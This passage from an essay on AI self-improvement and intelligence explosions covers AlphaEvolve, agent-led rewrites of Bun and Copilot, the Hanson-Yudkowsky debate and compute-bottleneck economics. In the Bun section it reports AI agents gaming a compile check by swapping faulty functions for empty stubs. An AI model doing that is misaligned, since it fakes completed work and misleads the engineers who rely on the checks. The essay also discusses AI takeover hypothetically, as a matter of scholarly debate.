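The scheduling rule gave Google the equivalent of about one extra machine for every 140 it already had, without building any. Software can substitute for infrastructure in this way, but the amounts are small. A saving of 1 per cent on a training run of 100 days brings the next model forward by one day. Since speeding up the calculation by 23 per cent saved only 1 per cent of the training time, that calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total.

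Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so these gains form a loop in which a model helps to train its successor more efficiently. The loop is very weak if it yields only a single 1 per cent saving, but Google can combine many such savings. Engineers also now spend days rather than weeks optimising this kind of calculation, which lets them try more ideas.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was using the system regularly in TPU design. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The chip-making company Substrate used it to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, run several times faster. The method also works without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source counterpart that matched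 or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The method works only if someone can write a good evaluator. That is easy enough for the task in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns a way of computing on encrypted data. A program can check whether the new code gives the right answers and measure how fast it runs. Other goals are much harder to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, so in such cases people still do the slowest part of the work.

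### Rewriting large programs

AI agents can also rewrite entire large tools. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically prevents many of the memory errors Bun had. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

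Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. Claude recorded the conclusions in a guide for the other agents, and a second file listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, shared these notes. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections.

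At first none of the new code worked. A compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up. They then used Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. In the two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

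The agents' work also showed why the quality of a check matters. When told to get all the code to compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds, and spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process. The million checks still missed some faults, and the finished version introduced 19 known new bugs, all since fixed, while removing 128 old ones.

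Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and has an interest in the story. But the new code is in everyday use, including in Claude Code, the scaffold that Sumner used for the rewrite, so Claude rebuilt part of its own tools. Claude Code now starts 10 per cent faster on Linux, but Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". An AI system can thus rebuild a tool very quickly without becoming much more capable.

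GitHub's engineers moved the scaffold that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's figures of about $120,000 for the AI and three weeks of Toub's own time, compared with an estimated one or two years for a whole team without agents. The work took longer than Bun's rewrite partly because the engineers replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, which the team checked with automated tests and human review.

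Both comparisons rest on engineers' estimates of work that nobody did by hand, and those estimates may well be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a traditional rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that engineers must also add to the new one.

These successes may not extend to every old program. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to think that AI will let a few engineers modernise a program of several million lines within months. The paper was criticising Microsoft's ambition for one engineer to rewrite a million lines in one month. Sumner's agents exceeded that pace, but they had a thorough set of tests, which many old systems lack.

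Engineer's Codex explains that rewrites suit agents so well because the old program serves as a detailed specification. Tests can show whether the new program behaves the same way, though agents may miss undocumented behaviour. A completely new program has no such specification, so someone must decide what it should do and how it should feel to use, and people often settle these questions only by trying things out.

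### The hardware underneath

AI systems have also begun to design physical tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that many of AI's potential benefits, such as faster laboratory research, depend on its ability to act in the physical world. Fable 5.2 can also control robots well enough to unscrew a bottle cap.

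Building physical tools takes longer than writing software. A failed program wastes a few minutes and some electricity, and one that works can be on a million computers the same day. AlphaEvolve can propose a better circuit within days, but a factory still has to make the chip. AI can therefore build software tools very quickly when a program can check the results, but those tools all run on hardware that people and their machines built.

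Sumner ran into this limit on a small scale. The agents shared a rented Amazon computer whose disk was too slow for them, and a single search command could freeze the work for minutes. Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk's speed setting. Raising it would have fixed the problem, because Amazon already had the faster equipment installed.

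## Have tools that improve tools ever led to an explosion?

People were using tools to make better tools long before an AI agent edited its own scaffold. If such loops tended to run away, history should contain examples. In 2008 Robin Hanson published a thought experiment about what a runaway loop would look like, and it opened a long online debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means extremely rapid self-improvement.

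### The UberTool company

Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle. For example, a lathe cuts screws, and a more accurate screw makes a more accurate lathe. When the circle is short and each tool greatly helps the next, the whole set can improve very quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement.

Hanson imagines a venture capitalist reading a business plan from UberTool Corp. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another, and it wants millions of dollars to make them rapidly improve one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are far below everyone else's, it plans to enter most industries and dominate them. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of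 success might justify the investment, but Hanson asks what could convince anyone that the chance is even that high.

Hanson is doubtful because these storms usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. The post doesn't name them, but a later one mentions humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming, which are probably the three he means.

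Tools that improve tools have sped up growth before, but across whole societies and over generations. Hanson notes that farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the winners and everyone else than the origin of life did, when a single form of life apparently eliminated every other. He attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. UberTool would therefore have to be much faster than the earlier speedups and much better at keeping its methods secret.

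Three cases are too few to show how likely a fourth is. Yudkowsky replied that an UberTool would have to be an innovation on the scale of brains, farming or industry. But if someone could honestly say that an invention was much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller effect than farming did.

### Engelbart's team

Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, had come closer to trying the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building computer tools. His team would use each improvement to make the next. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, email, video conferencing and linked documents much like today's web pages.

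Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. But if a small group could pull away from everyone else by improving its own tools, his team had an excellent chance. It had a head start of many years on one of the century's most powerful technologies. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson observes that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

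Hanson argues that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Hanson then asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to improve itself until it takes over the world, if nobody would expect that of UberTool.

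Yudkowsky's "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" gives a different reason for the failure. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as typing and rearranging text, but most of the work happens in brain processes that people cannot observe in themselves. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because the writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments.

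Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 per cent gain would not matter much unless it led to further gains. He compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When its developers run it on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster, but it gets no better at optimising, so a second pass makes it no faster.

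In another of his examples, a 50 per cent boost to productivity leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. The company ends up about two-thirds more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67) and then stops improving. That is a good result for a business, but the company still cannot beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

Dependence on outsiders weakens the loop further. If a company creates only 1 per cent of the technical progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent. To pull ahead, a company would have to do most of the work that drives its progress itself. In the same debate, Yudkowsky discusses nanotechnology as a way for a group to stop depending on suppliers of parts and energy. He also says the outcome would differ if the UberTool were a mind that could take over more and more of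 the outside world's intellectual labour.

We can't tell from history which explanation is right. Engelbart's funding ran out, so nobody saw how far his team could have gone. Yudkowsky made up his percentages for illustration, and he admits that he inferred a lot from a single paper. If he is right, an AI system that can do the inventing itself fixes the main weakness in Engelbart's loop, but if Hanson is right, the system still needs thousands of small discoveries that come from using tools in many different settings. Hanson said in the debate that he did not see why AI systems would build on their early gains any more than human tool teams do.

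Many copies of an AI system could also form a community of users. They could use one another's tools, report faults and fix them, making some of those small discoveries. But they would find fewer of the faults that appear only when a surgeon or an accountant uses the tool for real work.

### Intel's chips

Intel's loop lasted much longer than Engelbart's. Naam described it in a 2010 article that Vinding quotes. Intel's engineers use computers to design microprocessors. Faster chips let them run more detailed simulations and leave more of the design work to software, which helps them produce the next generation of chips. Naam calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence because no person could do what its teams and computers do together. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company became larger, and Naam concludes that such loops also meet forces that hold them back. In 2026 he calculated the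 strength of AI's loop to support a similar conclusion about AI.

Progress in chips is a better measure of the loop than a company's growth, because a firm that already supplies most of its market has few customers left to win. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled every eighteen months to two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. The doublings did not speed up, even though each generation of engineers had much better computers than the last. Intel also could not keep the benefit to itself, since it sold its chips to anyone who wanted them, and it later lost its manufacturing lead to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

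Yudkowsky had already answered this argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), in response to a commenter who had claimed that Moore's Law was recursive. He gives the example of someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. If they spend the interest, the bond raises their income only once, and their cumulative earnings still grow linearly, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If they kept reinvesting the interest, each gain would increase the next, and the money would grow exponentially.

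Yudkowsky suggests testing which kind of process Intel has by changing the engineers' computers and watching how their pace changes. He guesses that engineers restricted to computers from 1998 would need perhaps nineteen months for each doubling instead of eighteen. With sealed computers from 2018, which would give them more computing power but no knowledge from the future, they might need seventeen. He thinks computing power was not the bottleneck, because Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers.

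A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many old computers together, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder. Nobody in the exchange had figures from Intel. The old computers would have been expensive, since doubling every eighteen months makes computing about a hundred times cheaper over ten years. If computing had been 1 per cent of Intel's budget, buying the same amount at 1998 prices would have cost as much as the entire budget. Yudkowsky's guess of one extra month is therefore reasonable only if Intel spent a very small share of its budget on computing or could manage with much less computing.

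He then imagines that the engineers are software running on the chips they design, so that faster chips make them think faster. In the ordinary world, chip speed s grows exponentially with time t, or s = eᵗ in suitable units. Let y be the amount of time the engineers experience. If chip speed depends on how long they have worked, and their own speed depends on the chips, then

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

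where C is a fixed date. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second takes nine, the third takes four and a half, and all the later ones fit into the first three years.

Yudkowsky does not think this would happen, since physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. He uses the equation to show how much stronger the loop becomes when the chips speed up the engineers who design them. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings in the future would make progress 64 times as fast. If chip design then stalled for ten years of the engineers' own time, less than two months would pass for the rest of the world.

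The calculation assumes that the engineers' robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the chips. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and says that if physical work is the limit, the equation should use the speed of the machinery instead. Suppose that each doubling initially takes twelve months of thinking and six months of building, and that only the thinking gets faster, halving in time with each doubling. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching but never falling below six months. Growth approaches three times its starting speed, which would transform the industry, but it does not become infinitely fast.

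Growth can also accelerate for ever without reaching infinity by a fixed date, a possibility that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls important but neglected. If the nth doubling took 12/n months, the first four would take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Each doubling would be shorter than the one before, but the total time would grow without limit, so growth would never reach infinity.

Hanson objected that a loop of tools that improve one another does not have to produce accelerating growth, and that Yudkowsky's model leaves out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that many loops stall, and that with poor enough returns a loop can be slower than the process it replaced. But he did identify a real difference between Intel and a self-improving AI. Intel's computers improved enormously while its engineers' brains stayed the same, so we can't tell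 from Intel's history what would happen if the designers improved too.

### Chollet's essay on civilisation as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, applied a similar argument to the whole of civilisation in a 2017 essay first titled "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture as well as a brain. A scientist who makes a discovery relies on computers, colleagues, notes, mathematical notation and decades of other people's work. On this view, our surroundings limit what we can achieve more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would not change much.

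Chollet adds in the essay that this larger system has been improving itself for a very long time. Scientists build instruments and theories that help later scientists, yet he holds that our ability to solve problems has grown only linearly. In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but argues that improving one part of a system tends to turn another part into the bottleneck.

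Chollet also observes that billions of people have lived and none has alone designed an intelligence greater than their own. Florent Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, replies that every achievement is unprecedented until someone manages it. Crivello, who says he has no special expertise in AI, adds that nobody would have to rely on a single machine, because the owners of one capable system could run a million copies of it.

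Crivello agrees that the century people are born in affects what they can do far more than their IQ does, but thinks brains are the bottleneck at the frontier of knowledge. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, while many physicists had better positions and more colleagues to talk to. AI companies were offering researchers pay packages in the millions, which suggests that talented people were scarcer than equipment. But Einstein needed little more than pen and paper, so his example is weak evidence about fields that depend on expensive apparatus. High salaries show that an extra researcher was valuable at the time, but a company with a million artificial researchers might be short of computers instead.

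The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with more of Chollet's essay. He thinks intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have greatly influenced history, and he doesn't expect progress to come from simulating a population of geniuses. He also accepts much of what Chollet believes about tools, but he disagrees that progress is linear. He argues that science has been accelerating because scientists use earlier results to obtain new ones. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and computer simulations now help physicists.

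Crivello and Chollet disagree partly because they measure different things. Crivello points to world output per person, which has risen enormously over the past 500 years, mostly near the end of that period. Chollet is talking about the ability to solve problems, which has no agreed unit. If a technology's power doubles every two years, its power follows a steep upward curve when plotted over time, while the number of doublings follows a straight line. Someone who thinks each doubling brings one equally important advance will therefore see linear progress where someone else sees exponential progress.

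Yudkowsky also replied to the essay, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He denies that he or any other major writer on the subject thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its environment. But he argues that some minds work well in a much wider range of environments than others, which is why humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

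Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that real problems contain patterns, and gives the example of an unfamiliar coin. After M heads and N tails, a simple rule estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), or about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but it misses patterns such as strict alternation between heads and tails. A person would soon notice these, so human learning is more general than the rule. Neither would help in a world where past flips were no guide to future ones, but we do not live in such a world.

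His best evidence against Chollet comes from the board game Go. Human players learn Go from teachers and from centuries of recorded games, so most of their skill is external in Chollet's sense. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, also began with human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. A machine can therefore sometimes rebuild by itself what a culture took centuries to accumulate. This was possible in Go because a computer can play millions of games quickly and determine the winner of each with certainty, whereas chemists have no test that quick and certain for whether a new compound is poisonous.

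### How Vinding's forecast has turned out

Vinding tests two models against growth figures. In the first, cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck, and the economy might double within months or even weeks once machines surpass enough of our abilities. In the second, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many, so machines overtake people gradually, over decades or even centuries, and growth does not explode.

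Vinding argues that if the first model were right, growth should already be rising, since computers have surpassed people at one mental task after another since about 1950. Instead, world economic growth fell from more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. The economy doubled about three times after 1960, and at every earlier point in history, growth was faster after three doublings than before them. Part of Vinding's explanation is that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps often work at around 90 per cent efficiency, so their efficiency cannot double.

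Slower population growth also explains part of the decline. The world's population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and a little over 1 per cent in the 2010s, which accounts for somewhat less than half of the fall in economic growth. That part of the fall has nothing to do with whether clever machines speed things up. It may even support the first model, because it suggests that growth slowed for lack of additional workers, a shortage that AI systems could fill.

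Vinding's economic forecast has held so far. In 2023 Vinding gave less than a 10 per cent chance that either American or world output would more than double by 2027. World output has grown by only about a tenth since 2023. Growth was still about 3 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, and there has been no explosion in 2026. There is less sign of the further gradual decline that Vinding thought most likely, since growth is about the same as in the 2010s.

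However, these figures would take time to show whether the first model is right. Vinding discusses a version in which growth takes off only when machines surpass people at particular skills, such as strategic planning or writing code. AI agents only recently became good enough to rewrite large programs, and companies take time to reorganise around a new tool, so the effect on world output could still come.

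The forecast about supercomputers has also held. From 1993 to 2013, the speed of the world's fastest listed machine nearly doubled every year. By the early 2020s the leader was about ten times slower than that trend implied, which Vinding took as a sign that hardware progress was running out. The gap has since widened. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, is about 50 times as fast as the leader of 2013. If the old trend had continued, the leader would have been nearly 2,000 times as fast as the 2013 machine by then, and about 7,000 times as fast by late 2026. But the official ranking is a poor guide to the hardware available for AI, because it ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which AI systems mostly don't need, and because AI companies seldom enter their largest machines.

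Vinding's suggestion that AI growth might already have peaked has turned out to be wrong. In 2023 Vinding noted that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing more slowly than before, and gave three reasons to expect progress in their capabilities to slow within a few years. If the earlier trend continued, a single model was projected to cost more than the entire output of the United States by about 2026. Computer memory was also improving far more slowly than the models were growing, and developers had nearly used up the available high-quality text.

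The point about cost was right, as no company spends anything like America's entire output on a model. But capabilities sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures. Developers got more from each model by having it reason at length and by training it on tasks that programs could check. Vinding correctly expected one input to become scarce, but did not allow for how much developers could gain by using others.

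## How can one scarce input cap progress, however much intelligence is added?

AI developers have so far got around shortages of one input by using more of another. An intelligence explosion would be a much harder test of this substitution, because the amount of thinking could grow thousands of times while the number of chips hardly changed. Economists have a standard formula for how far a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one, and much of the recent debate about takeoff is about one number in that formula.

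### The weakest link

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that a single bottleneck can slow a growth process. Suppose an algorithm spends nine-tenths of its running time on steps engineers can speed up and one-tenth on a step they can't. Even if the engineers make the faster steps instantaneous, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. He finds it implausible that mining, factory building and power generation could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and any one of them could delay the whole process of self-improvement.

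The arithmetic is correct, but even with a tenfold limit on its speedup, AI research could fit a year's progress at the present pace into about five weeks. Engineers who cannot speed up a slow step can try to use it less often. Anyone who applies this argument to AI research therefore needs to show how large the slow part is and why it cannot shrink.

Thorstad credits the argument to the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They build on an observation by William Baumol. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, as in farming, its products become so cheap that they make up a shrinking share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share. Growth eventually depends mostly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

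Computers have improved far more than power stations. By the economists' figures, the fastest computer of 2016 was more than a hundred billion times as fast as Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943. Power stations became only modestly more efficient over the same period, and Carnot's theorem, a law of physics, limits how much of their heat they can turn into useful work. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people's desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

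Aghion and colleagues also consider what would happen if a machine's cognitive ability exploded. If physical tasks are essential and stay as productive as before, economic output might rise only modestly. But if the machine can also make physical tasks far more productive, output explodes too. The outcome depends on whether intelligence can improve the scarce input itself, which their model does not determine.

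They also show that weak links can hold growth back without stopping it. Suppose only people can do certain research tasks, but every year machines take over a constant fraction of those that remain. A fixed number of human researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so research can speed up exponentially even if machines never take over the last task.

### The argument as a formula

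AI research has two main inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. Cognitive labour is the thinking that human or AI researchers do. Research compute is the computing power they use for experiments, not for serving customers or training the final model. In a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better software alone, cognitive labour grows enormously while research compute stays fixed.

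Tom Davidson applies the economists' formula to this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough:

Y = [a × Kᵖ + (1 − a) × Lᵖ]^(1/p)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. Each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so K = 1 and L = 1 give Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters today compared with labour. If a is 0.5, increasing either input by 1 per cent raises the pace by about half a per cent.

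The number p describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1/(1 − p). An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to p = 0. Above 1, work could continue without one of the inputs, whichever it is.

A negative p puts a ceiling on the pace. As L grows, Lᵖ shrinks towards zero, because a negative power means dividing by a larger and larger number. With K = 1 and a = 0.5, the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5, so the pace always stays below 0.5^(1/p). This ceiling is twice today's pace if p is −1, about 6 times if p is −0.4, and 32 times if p is −0.2. If p is 0, the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 it turns into Kᵃ × L^(1 − a). With the same K and a, this is the square root of L, which has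 no ceiling.

The table shows how many times faster software progress becomes as cognitive labour grows and research compute stays the same.

| p | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

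With ten times the labour, it makes little difference whether p is −0.4 or 0. With a thousand times the labour, the pace rises 4.9 times if p is −0.4 and 32 times if p is 0, and the gap keeps widening after that. A compute bottleneck that strongly limits the later stages of an intelligence explosion could therefore be almost unnoticeable at first. A laboratory whose research doubled in speed after it added AI researchers would learn very little about where the ceiling was.

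Thorstad's algorithm is a special case of the formula. When p is −1, the formula gives the speed of a job whose steps happen one after another, where a is the share of time spent on the step nobody can speed up. If a is 0.1, the job can become at most ten times as fast.

The ceiling also depends heavily on a, the compute weight, which Davidson assumes is 0.5. With p at −0.4, a weight of 0.3 would raise the ceiling from about 6 to about 20, and a weight of 0.7 would lower it to 2.4. So knowing p exactly would not be enough to predict the maximum pace.

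AI can keep becoming more capable even if its pace of improvement is capped. AI software that improved at six times today's pace for ten years would become far more capable. But good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping the same pace takes more and more effort. Once extra labour stops helping, nothing offsets this, and progress on fixed hardware starts to slow.

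### A number from American factories

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It knew of no good estimate of p for AI research, so it used evidence from elsewhere in the economy. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that, with a similar elasticity, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before AI systems became ten times as efficient.

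An elasticity of 0.7 means p is about −0.43 and the ceiling is about 5. Davidson rounds p to −0.4 and gets 6. He is not sure how Epoch AI arrived at its figure of less than ten times, but he agrees that an explosion could never become very fast under such a low ceiling. He reports that economists' estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between just under 2 and about 100.

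Models of AI and economic growth mostly use numbers from the pessimistic part of this range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that they set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, which would give a ceiling of 2 to 4 with equal weights. But these values also come from the wider economy, not from studies of AI laboratories.

Davidson's most convincing objection is that the studies behind these estimates typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. In the formula, doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies the pace by 1.38 if p is −0.4 and by 1.41 if p is 0. An economist would need extremely good data to tell these apart. Yet with 100,000 times the labour, the pace is multiplied by 5.5 if p is −0.4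 and by 316 if p is 0.

This objection weakens the case for a low ceiling but gives no reason to expect a high one. Nobody has checked that p stays constant over such a huge range, and it could get worse as well as better. For example, the first extra researchers might save a lot of compute by catching careless mistakes in experiments, while the ten-thousandth might find none left to catch.

### More workers or better ones

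Factory data also show the effect of hiring more workers, but not the effect of workers becoming much cleverer or thinking much faster. Davidson considers this a serious flaw, because research depends on the quality of thinking much more than factory work does. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher in a laboratory were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

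If that guess is right, p must be above −0.4 with equal weights. At −0.4 the ceiling would be 5.7, and the gain from bringing everyone up to the best human standard would already exceed it. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though. The best researchers may also owe some of their success to having more computing power than their colleagues, which they could not all have at once.

Davidson similarly judges that a limit below 10 times today's pace is implausible and that one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. With unlimited thinking, a laboratory could design far better experiments, run smaller ones, stop the unpromising ones early and make all its programs more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no similar ways to save on machinery. Davidson concludes that p for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling, and the savings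 he lists are not enough to establish whether the limit is 8 or 80 times today's pace.

Davidson also expects the bottleneck to weaken with time. Economists who study longer periods tend to find higher values of p, perhaps because companies that suddenly have plenty of labour and little equipment eventually invent methods that suit this mix. This takes years or decades in ordinary industries, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. The new research methods would still need testing, and if the tests take a lot of computing, a shortage of computing would delay the switch to methods that use less of it.

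Davidson gives a deliberately extreme example in which an unlimited number of AI researchers replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that thinking can in principle replace an experiment. But it would not save chips, because the AI researchers run on chips too, and a language model that multiplies two numbers by reasoning uses vastly more computing power than a chip that multiplies them directly.

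### Several routes to the same place

The formula assumes that every project needs both inputs, so progress stalls if either runs short. Davidson replies that AI can improve by several routes, only one of which has to work. Developers might learn enough from small experiments, build better scaffolds, or use models to generate training data for later models. Each route has its own value of p, and laboratories would choose the one that makes the best use of abundant thinking.

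The scaffold experiments of Zhang and colleagues support part of this reply, since they more than doubled an agent's score without retraining the model inside it. But the search took about two weeks of running and testing agents on one benchmark. Models also use compute when they generate training data. Routes that all need compute can run short of it at the same time, and then having several of them helps much less. A single route that needs little compute would be enough only if it kept producing gains. Better scaffolds could bring large gains for a year and then stop, because the model inside has become the limit.

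### Cheaper experiments and bigger models

The factory comparison also treats the scarce input as fixed, and Davidson argues that this is wrong for AI. Researchers need compute to run experiments. If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, which removes the ceiling in the formula. Ten times the labour with ten times the experiments gives ten times the pace, whatever the value of p.

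A sceptic can answer that researchers mainly need experiments close in size to the largest models. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments that each use 1 per cent of its chips. Its algorithms then become ten times as efficient, so it could run 1,000 experiments of the old kind. But it also uses the new algorithms to train a much more capable model on all its chips. A test at 1 per cent of the new model's scale still takes 1 per cent of the chips, so the laboratory can still run only 100 of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that better algorithms alone do not remove the bottleneck if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

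The laboratory could avoid this for a while by making its models cheaper to run but not more capable. It would gain more AI researchers and more experiments, but the researchers would be no cleverer. Davidson relies partly on AI researchers becoming cleverer, so he cannot count on both advantages in full.

Davidson has two replies to the sceptic. First, researchers may be able to predict how an idea will work in a large model from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. Second, over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but he says it did not.

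The historical reply is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which extra researchers add nothing unless laboratories also run more large experiments. It does not show that laboratories could have kept up the pace on fixed hardware. While near-frontier experiments became scarcer, laboratories hired many more people and bought far more chips, so they could run many more small and medium-sized experiments. Chan and colleagues warn that, because software and compute grew together, some gains that researchers credit to better software may have required the extra compute.

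The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a great deal of compute but relatively small ones when they use little, so someone who tested it only on a small scale could easily have underrated it. In work published by Epoch AI, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. They found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

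But human researchers made all those discoveries. Much better researchers might recognise from small experiments which ideas will work at scale. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly improve these predictions. So how much compute limits progress depends partly on a skill that AI systems might acquire.

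### Davidson's odds

Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware. Effective training compute is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so on fixed hardware the whole increase would have to come from better algorithms.

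This definition is demanding because a 100,000-fold increase is almost 17 doublings. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate, 17 doublings would take a little over six years. A laboratory would need to average more than six times that pace to fit them into one year.

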